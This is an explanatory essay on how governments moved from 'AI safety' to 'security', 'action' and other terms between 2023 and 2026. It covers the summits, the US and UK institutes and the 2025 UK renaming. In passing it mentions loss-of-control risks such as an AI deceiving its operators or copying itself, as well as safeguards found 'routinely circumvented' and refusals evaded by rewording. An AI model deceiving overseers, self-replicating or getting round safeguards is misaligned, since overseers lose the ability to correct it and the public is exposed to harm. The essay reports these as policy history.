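# Why governments stopped saying "AI safety" after 2024, and what the change of words shows

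## How governments came to speak of "AI safety", 2023 to 2024

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse, or operators losing the ability to correct or stop a system. Some users of the term also include social harms such as discrimination, misinformation and job loss. Governments took up the term in 2023, when the United Kingdom held an "AI Safety Summit" and the UK and the United States each founded an "AI Safety Institute". Within two years they were dropping it. In 2025 France held an "AI Action Summit", the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the US president told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" itself with "Super Intelligence". People dispute whether governments also gave up the concern,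 and the answer depends largely on what the term covered when ministers first adopted it.

### What "safety" and "security" meant

The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The definition covered almost any harm, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or the whole world, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The paper defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or to leak information about them.

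If a user who means harm asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it explains the steps, that is a safety failure under the 2023 definitions, and a case of misuse. If a criminal group breaks into the developer's servers and copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the theft is a security failure. If the group then removes the safeguards and gets the same instructions from its stolen copy, the security failure has led to a safety failure. A user who gets round the public chatbot's refusals by rewording a request is harder to classify, because that user is attacking the system, as the thieves did, but wants only the harmful answer. The government put breaking safeguards under a joint heading, "system safety and security", and declared both subjects in scope.

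Since 2025, UK and US officials have used "AI security" in a different sense, to mean protecting states and citizens from AI-enabled threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. In this sense, the nerve-agent recipe is a security matter whether or not anyone broke into a system to get it. Biased advice from a chatbot, which ministers in 2023 listed among the harms of AI, is hard to fit under either meaning. Loss of control is also an awkward fit because, although a system that escapes its operators may well threaten citizens, it need not involve a hostile state or criminal.

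American advisers read "safety" just as widely. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts who advise the president, heard two panels of specialists in March 2024 and concluded that "AI safety is expansive". NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) counts as safety problems a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin, phishing messages that criminals write with a language model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes. The committee urged the US institute not to favour one kind of risk over the rest, though it called the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative for the time being. It also noted that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system can do and ignored how people use it or what it does to society. Its members included a co-founder of the AI developer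 Anthropic, executives from Google and Microsoft, a trade unionist and the head of a research group on technology and society. Such a mixed committee could agree on a broad definition, but anyone who disliked one item on the list then had a reason to distrust the whole.

### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute existed before it had "safety" in its name. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced it as a taskforce in April 2023. According to *National Institutes for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute, and its purpose stayed the same throughout. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier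 AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), to a House of Lords committee. It launched on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The hosts capped the summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and its declaration had 29 signatories. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and senior figures at Microsoft and Meta praised the new institute in the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In the same announcement, ministers promised to test models before and after release for every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to what they called "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely.

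The founding paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. For the evaluations ministers set four areas:

- capabilities that could help malicious actors, for example in cybercrime, disinformation or the making of biological and chemical weapons;
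- effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and of its protection against attack;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself.

The institute had substantial funding but no regulatory powers. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and ministers committed to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show the need. The UK Government stated that the institute was "not a regulator", and that it would not determine regulation, designate any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its access to models depended on pledges that companies had made to the taskforce. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the government and the developer, but had to rely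 on one of them to act.

The American institute came out of a wider programme. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. TIME summarised the order as addressing threats to civil rights, privacy and national security while promoting innovation. Defense One (2024) reported that by the following summer it had led to guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule that applied non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. American politicians therefore encountered "safe AI" in the same package as civil-rights policy, and its opponents later made use of that link.

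Biden's administration announced the institute two days after he signed the order. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) said in its press release that the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's staff were to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks.

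This institute was weaker than the British one. It could not compel a developer to hand over a model, so testing before or after release was voluntary. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, when the UK was spending about ten times as much, and had not written it into law. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked legislators to make the institute permanent by statute and to fund research and the testing of models before deployment (ITI and ARI 2024). Their request suggests that a good part of the industry was comfortable with the institute as it was. Without a statute, the institute got its name and mandate from the executive branch, and a new administration could change either without a vote.

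### From Seoul to San Francisco

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more commitments from companies than from states. By CSIS's count, only 11 signatories, including the European Union, backed its declaration, while a number of AI companies signed a commitment on frontier AI safety. At the summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for her department's AI safety institute and proposed a global network of similar institutes. The Department of Commerce quoted her argument for the network: "Safety fosters innovation". Biden administration officials were already saying that safety helped industry, well before the next administration's officials presented it as an obstacle.

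The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the network's founding statement in Seoul and looked likely to join, but the US announced in September that the last place would go to Kenya. China was not a member, although it had attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out.

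The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members agreed to work together on synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Governments and philanthropic bodies had put up $11 million for research on the first of these, which covers fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. That week the US and UK institutes also shared early findings from a pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", TIME reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the meeting that such testing should become mandatory.

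Just before the meeting, the US institute had announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from the departments of defense, energy, homeland security and health. It covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. All of these would count as "AI security" in the sense officials have used since 2025. The two institutes' best-known technical work of 2024 had much the same focus, and both called it safety work. The institutes were therefore already working on security before the later renamings, which matters for judging how much the renamings changed.

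### The case against the word

Some members of Congress had tried to take "safety" out of the US institute's name before the election. On 9 September 2024, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced *H.R. 9497* (2024), a bill to establish the institute in law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The House science committee approved it by voice vote two days later. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said she was "disappointed" by the new name but voted for the bill. According to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), she granted that the change might look cosmetic and that the mission would stay the same, but she expected confusion at home and abroad. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) describes her remarks on the bill, which were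 also about its limited funding, as the only dissent in a friendly session.

A rival Senate bill kept the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", but even in 2024 the name was a poor guide to the mandate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of sister bodies in other countries. Yet its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) judged the House bill, which did not have "safety" in the title, to have the more "safety-focused mission". The House bill explicitly covered helping federal agencies reduce AI risks and assessing threats to national security. The Senate bill covered the detection of synthetic content and allowed 30 staff, compared with 15 in the House bill. Neither bill gave the body enforcement powers.

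Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, objected to more than the institute's name. When the committee took up the Senate bill in July, he proposed several amendments. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that one of them was an attempt to undo protections in Biden's order. He later stopped the bill, arguing that it would let the administration over-regulate AI, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). His spokesman said in February 2025 that the committee's Republicans saw the institute as the product of an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". But Todd Young, the bill's Republican co-author, had said in 2024 that he would reintroduce it even if that meant renaming the institute.

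Cruz set out his case most fully in a letter to the attorney general on 21 November 2024, while the network was meeting in San Francisco. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, he put "safety" in quotation marks and wrote that its advocates defined the risks to it as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and harm to the environment. He then argued that safety standards would let officials censor what Americans write and read. He also called the UK institute a "regulator", although its founding paper explicitly states that it is not one, and his definition of the risks omitted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the same paper includes. But the part he attacked was in the official programme. British ministers had named bias and misinformation at the launch, Biden's advisers had insisted on including discrimination, and NIST had issued guidance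 that covered "mis- and disinformation or hate speech". Cruz treated one part of a very broad programme as the whole, and the breadth of the official definitions made that easy.

A narrower definition would probably not have persuaded him. At one hearing, GovTech reported, he also dismissed warnings about AI's future dangers as far-fetched and blamed them on "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs". Other critics cared more about procedure. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the institute's Adam Thierer called the Republican hostility a backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree.

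Donald Trump had made the order a campaign issue soon after Biden signed it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Republicans repeated the pledge in their July 2024 platform. They called the order "dangerous", accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as Fortune (2024) reported. The pledge did not use the word "safety" and left open what would happen to the institute. Trump won the election on 5 November, two weeks before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The delegates therefore made their plans under an American chair whose future was uncertain. The next summit was three months away, in Paris, and its title no longer included "safety".

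## The Paris "AI Action Summit", February 2025

### A new title

South Korea dropped "safety" from the summit's title before France did. It called its May 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit and made innovation and inclusion core themes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that July. France, which had volunteered to host the next full summit, put "action" where "safety" had been. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the choice. She is an engineer with a doctorate in AI and had just co-chaired a national commission whose report called existential risks from powerful AI hypothetical.

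She gave two reasons on a Washington AI Network podcast in July 2024 (Washington AI Network, 2024). She said that the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people from being "on the front foot". She also said that, after two summits, the hosts wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

That second reason could have led to a stricter safety policy than Bletchley's. Bouverot thought companies had made enough voluntary pledges. When the interviewer objected that nobody checks such pledges, she agreed, and said France wanted to move towards technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. She also wanted testers to publish their results, except where national security was at stake. But she doubted that talk of frontier models and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) meant much to ordinary citizens.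 She would rather have the summit discuss how AI could detect cancer, change education and help with climate change.

France had commercial reasons too. In *From Safety To Action* (2025), the security analyst Hugo Neuillé points to Mistral AI, a French developer then valued at over $6 billion, and to the efforts of France, Germany and Italy to loosen the EU's AI Act on behalf of such firms. Macron was open about this interest in his editorial for the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, where he called AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence" and wrote that Europe had to support its own talents and businesses to lead.

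Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment described France as resisting a "securitization" of AI led by the US and the UK, meaning that those governments presented AI as a security threat to make exceptional measures seem justified. They warned that this approach could concentrate AI development in a few countries. On this reading, Bletchley's safety agenda was a security agenda from the start, and France objected to it for that reason. But the analysts also warned that France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own companies.

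The French government was still working on safety. In May 2024 it had issued a joint declaration with China that addressed safety and existential risks, and on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, it announced its counterpart to the safety institutes, INESIA, as Neuillé reports.

### One track out of five

Safety had been the whole agenda at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of "Trusted AI", one of five tracks. The others were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The organisers treated safety as a means of getting people to use AI. They wrote that safety and security were "central to trust", and that trust was a precondition for their overarching aim, AI in the public interest.

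The trust track covered AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. The organisers also promised to "take stock" of the safety pledges that leading companies had made. Alongside the summit, they planned a half-day crisis exercise in which 250 to 300 AI designers and cybersecurity experts would work through several attacks and failures involving AI.

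That brief omits loss of control, which British ministers had told their institute to test for. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence that AI systems could escape human control, and she attributed Bletchley's interest in the idea to "a bit of a science fiction moment" after ChatGPT arrived. The French programme therefore covered less of the most extreme risk than the British one did, but more of almost everything else, including jobs, energy use and the concentration of the AI market in a few firms.

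The meeting was also about ten times as large. CSIS counted more than 1,000 attendees from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. India co-chaired. CSIS thought the size made consensus harder but suited the host's wish to attract investors.

### Europe promises simpler rules

Macron addressed the investors at the end of the first day, 10 February. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), is largely a sales pitch. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, offered the country's nuclear electricity to data centres ("plug, baby, plug"), and urged European companies to buy European AI. He then told the investors that Europe was "most of the time too slow" and had to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". For data centres and market authorisations, he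 promised a "Notre-Dame approach", named after the rebuilding of the Paris cathedral to a fixed deadline. This meant setting a date, streamlining the procedures, and putting one person in charge.

The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, likewise promised to simplify the rules and apply them in a business-friendly way, according to China Daily's *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI* (2025). The AI Act's first provisions had taken effect only on 2 February. The day after Virkkunen's promise, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €150 billion from private companies and investors.

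Macron still supported regulation, telling the summit on Tuesday 11 February, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. This is compatible with what he said on Monday if he meant faster permits then and a framework for trustworthy AI on Tuesday, but on Monday he also spoke of simplifying European regulation in general. CSIS noted that when he described a European model of AI, he mentioned copyright, creativity and the protection of children, but left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been the EU's key terms since 2020.

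The summit did not change any European law. The promises came a day before the American vice-president spoke, so his speech cannot have caused them. Washington may still have influenced them, since President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January and China Daily described growing pressure on the EU to follow with lighter regulation.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke on 11 February, on his first foreign trip in office. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by referring to the summit's old title, telling the leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias,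 and the administration would pursue growth that was good for workers.

Vance argued for putting opportunity before caution. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said that a new industrial revolution would never happen if regulation deterred people from taking risks. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said; it would take reliable power plants and chip factories. His argument was about priorities. It left open how likely or how bad the harms would be, and he did not try to show that the worries raised at Bletchley were mistaken. He did dismiss one widely shared fear, telling the summit that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings.

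He then said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those who already dominate the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether it would serve the public or the incumbent. His example of the burden on small firms was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said it leaves them to choose between endless legal bills and the risk of huge fines, so some block European users.

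Some of the industry's behaviour fits this account. Leading developers had welcomed the British institute, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted testing to be mandatory. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed a California bill in 2024 that would have required the largest developers to put safeguards in place. Google also seems unlikely to have wanted safety rules to protect its position, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Paris the day before Vance spoke that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

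Rob Reich of Stanford University offered another rebuttal in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). He argued that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost, refuted the idea that safety advocacy merely protects corporations. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an incumbent has more reason to seek protection when its lead turns out to be fragile. In any case, Vance was questioning the motives of those who ask for rules, and a self-interested company can still be right that the public needs them.

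The third argument resembled one Senator Ted Cruz had made in November. Vance complained that governments, businesses and non-profits had used AI to push "ahistorical social agendas", and recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that keeping predators away from children online was different from keeping adults away from opinions the government disliked. But British ministers had counted bias among the safety problems, so Vance was asking for part of the safety agenda himself, though he defined bias differently and didn't call it "safety".

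He took security threats from abroad seriously. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and that his administration would "block such efforts, full stop". It would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. He warned other governments against cheap technology from such regimes, citing CCTV and 5G equipment. He treated both the theft of a model and an enemy's use of it as national security matters. None of his four main points dealt with accidents or loss of control.

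Vance added that his speech did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) quoted the line approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a column for the conservative Daily Signal. But Vance's only proposal in Paris for dealing with safety concerns was to keep American technology out of hostile hands.

Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called Vance's speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Von der Leyen spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay to listen. Her speech was about investment, supercomputers and a race whose leadership was still "up for grabs". In CSIS's view, Vance and Macron largely agreed on playing down risks and rights and emphasizing opportunity. They disagreed mainly about how far to cut regulation and whose companies should win.

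### Sixty signatures and two refusals

The summit's closing text was a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China, India, Japan and Germany, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries. Either way, about twice as many governments signed as at Bletchley. All ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes signed except the UK and the US.

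Signatories agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI, back an observatory on AI's energy use, and set up a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the pledges companies had made there, but added none.

The US government gave no public reason for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted. Accounts of its private objections overlap but differ. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Paris Summit*, an analysis from the European Policy Centre (EPC) in Brussels, reports that the delegation objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it does mention the environment and the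 UN. If the EPC's account is right, the Americans either objected to an earlier draft or got their way on existential risk, and still refused to sign.

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government did not complain that the text was too cautious. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said on the day that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and that safety should be "baked into AI from the outset". Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the spokesperson's two points almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the UK agreed with much of the declaration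 and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The British complaint describes the text accurately. The statement does not mention national security, and on governance the signatories mostly took note of existing discussions and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel. It is harder to say whether this was the real reason Britain refused to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas also saw a strategic alignment with Washington, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*.

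Downing Street denied that the refusal was meant to please Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Three days after the summit, the government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. But a government that wanted to please Washington might have done the same, and neither the letter nor the renaming can rule that out. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI.

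### The scientists in the back room

Many who had welcomed the Bletchley summit were dismayed by the Paris one. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Reich thought the hosts had reduced safety to an afterthought just as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were predicting that far more powerful systems would arrive soon.

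The critics' best evidence is how the summit treated the first International AI Safety Report. About 100 scientists, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had written it to set out what researchers agreed about the risks, and had published it shortly before the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the report was discussed in a back room. Presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks moved to hotels around the city, at events the participants had hastily organised themselves. RUSI judged that the hosts had "not so much deprioritised as excised" risk. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, in the newsletter Transformer, blamed Bouverot, who had dismissed existential risk as science fiction and so, in the newsletter's view, set the tone for everyone else. Banners in the main hall promoted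 "Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

Bouverot answered that the summit had room for more than one subject. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", The News (2025) quoted her as saying; there was also a "very real opportunity". She described the programme as a broader conversation than Bletchley's, and said that France had reflected the change of mood rather than caused it. In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers credited Bletchley with starting work on a scientific consensus, and wrote that the time had come for technical solutions and common standards. They could also point to a two-day scientific conference near Paris the week before the leaders met.

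These replies answer the charge that Paris should have been a second Bletchley, which France had never promised, but not the complaint about the companies' pledges. Bouverot had said in July that the summit would take stock of those pledges, and the press kit repeated this. In Seoul, a group of developers had pledged to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, and many did. Yet RUSI found that the programme included no follow-up, and CSIS reported that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit; they showed new products instead. Checking whether companies had kept their pledges would have been "action" in Bouverot's sense, and it required no view on whether AI might escape human control.

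Some observers welcomed the change of agenda. Tasioulas approved of the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric centred on existential threats, and thought the declaration better reflected common concerns about human rights, inclusion and work. A commentator for Tech Policy Press saw a return to genuine, foreseeable risks, although he feared governments might now neglect algorithmic bias along with existential risk. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, said governments should begin with science rather than science fiction, and called for pragmatic guardrails that still protected innovation.

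Present-day harms did not clearly gain the attention that extreme ones lost, which weakens this defence. RUSI found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. The exceptions were mostly away from the leaders' stage. Riana Pfefferkorn, another Stanford researcher, heard serious work on real-world harms at the side events, and Reich singled out the launch of ROOST, a project to provide free, open-source safety tools. The declaration contained little that was enforceable on discrimination, misinformation or jobs. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because there were so few tangible results, although India looked set to host the next one.

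## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after his government had refused to sign the Paris declaration. He chose to announce the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of foreign and defence ministers. He explained it in a press release and a speech that day, and in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February. The four texts are mostly consistent, but they differ on bias and loss of control.

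The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced most of the changes. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier models. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said he had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model) or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

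In the same release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic. Its new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the deal, and the two sides were to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei hoped British agencies would use Claude, his company's assistant, and said Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluations. Anthropic was becoming a partner in the government's growth plans while the institute tested its models. Kyle saw no tension between these roles. He told the conference that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, much as the French organisers had argued in Paris that week.

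Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, though his wording varied. According to the release, the institute would "not focus on" them. In Munich he said flatly that its scientists were not looking into free speech or deciding what counts as discrimination. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that their work "doesn't centre on" these subjects, which would allow some work on them. In his letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department dealt with them through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not promise either effort more money or staff.

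The institute's founding paper directed it to test for biased outputs and disinformation, and nobody had asked it to rule on free speech. Three months before Munich, Senator Ted Cruz had argued that such testing would lead to censorship. Kyle denied that charge almost point by point, whether or not he had Cruz in mind.

The press release does not mention loss of control. Anyone who read only that would have concluded that the institute now dealt with weapons, hackers and criminals. Kyle did discuss loss of control in his speech. He opened by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but went on to say that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In the statement and the letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report on the possibility of danger from the models themselves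 as well as from people misusing them.

### Whether the work changed

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", Kyle said in the release. In his written statement, he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. In an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said he was "rebranding" the institute because he wanted to be honest with the public about what it was actually doing. He said that for the past six or seven months he had watched its staff examine new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers, so that companies could deal with these before release.

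The promise is not literally true, since the same press release announces a new team. Kyle presumably meant that the existing work would continue, and the evidence mostly supports this. The institute's best-known test of 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered the model's technical abilities and safeguards but not bias. "Always" is still wrong about the mandate, which had included effects on society since 2023. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff worked on these effects before 2025. Probably only a small part of its work dealt with bias and social harms, although ministers had emphasised them when describing its purpose.

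Accounts differed on whether the remit had shrunk. The government called the institute's focus "clearer than ever". *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, described a broader role, extending beyond the more existential risks to fraud and child abuse. Both descriptions are defensible, because ministers added crimes to the remit and removed social harms. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried mainly about the partnership with the defence laboratory.

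The institute kept some research on society, notably on manipulation. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page featured a set of large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which it had published in *Science*. Persuasion is easy to defend as a security subject because hostile states run influence campaigns. That case is much harder to make for a recruitment tool that scores women lower, and social harms of that kind had no obvious place in the institute after the Munich announcement.

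### Mandate, money, staff and access

The word "safety" remained in use after the institute's name changed. *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, a 2025 notice on the grants website Research Connect, gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the "safety" of advanced AI. The founding mission of 2023, to minimise surprise from rapid advances, described much the same job in different words. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department, still referred to advancing "the scientific field of AI safety" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

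It is harder to tell whether the institute's funding changed. Ministers had promised in 2023 to keep it steady if the institute could show the need, and Kyle did not announce a cut or an increase in any of the four texts of February 2025. But the government was spending far more on building AI than on testing it. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that £1.6 billion was going into British AI capabilities, with £500 million going directly into companies and the rest into a hardware plan. The taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million.

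Kyle told his Munich audience that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on the capabilities and risks of AI, but he gave no number. In October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the number at "over a hundred" technical experts. That is a lot for a government body that pays less than AI companies do, though the two remarks don't show whether the team had grown. According to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By September the director was Henry de Zoete.

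De Zoete soon received a complaint from Parliament. Liam Byrne chaired the Business and Trade Committee and was gathering evidence for an inquiry into AI. In a letter of 7 September, he wrote that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

The institute had as little legal power to get access to models in 2026 as in 2023. It relied on the companies' goodwill, which was enough until September 2026. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that it had been one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading developers to keep new models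 from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that British scientists were evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

Kyle had presented the institute in Munich as a partner to Britain's allies, but one of those allies could end its early access by asking a few companies to withhold it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute should rely less on early access. They proposed that it use Inspect, its free evaluation software, to help build a British industry of independent AI testers. Testers in several countries, including the US, already used Inspect.

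### The Alignment Project

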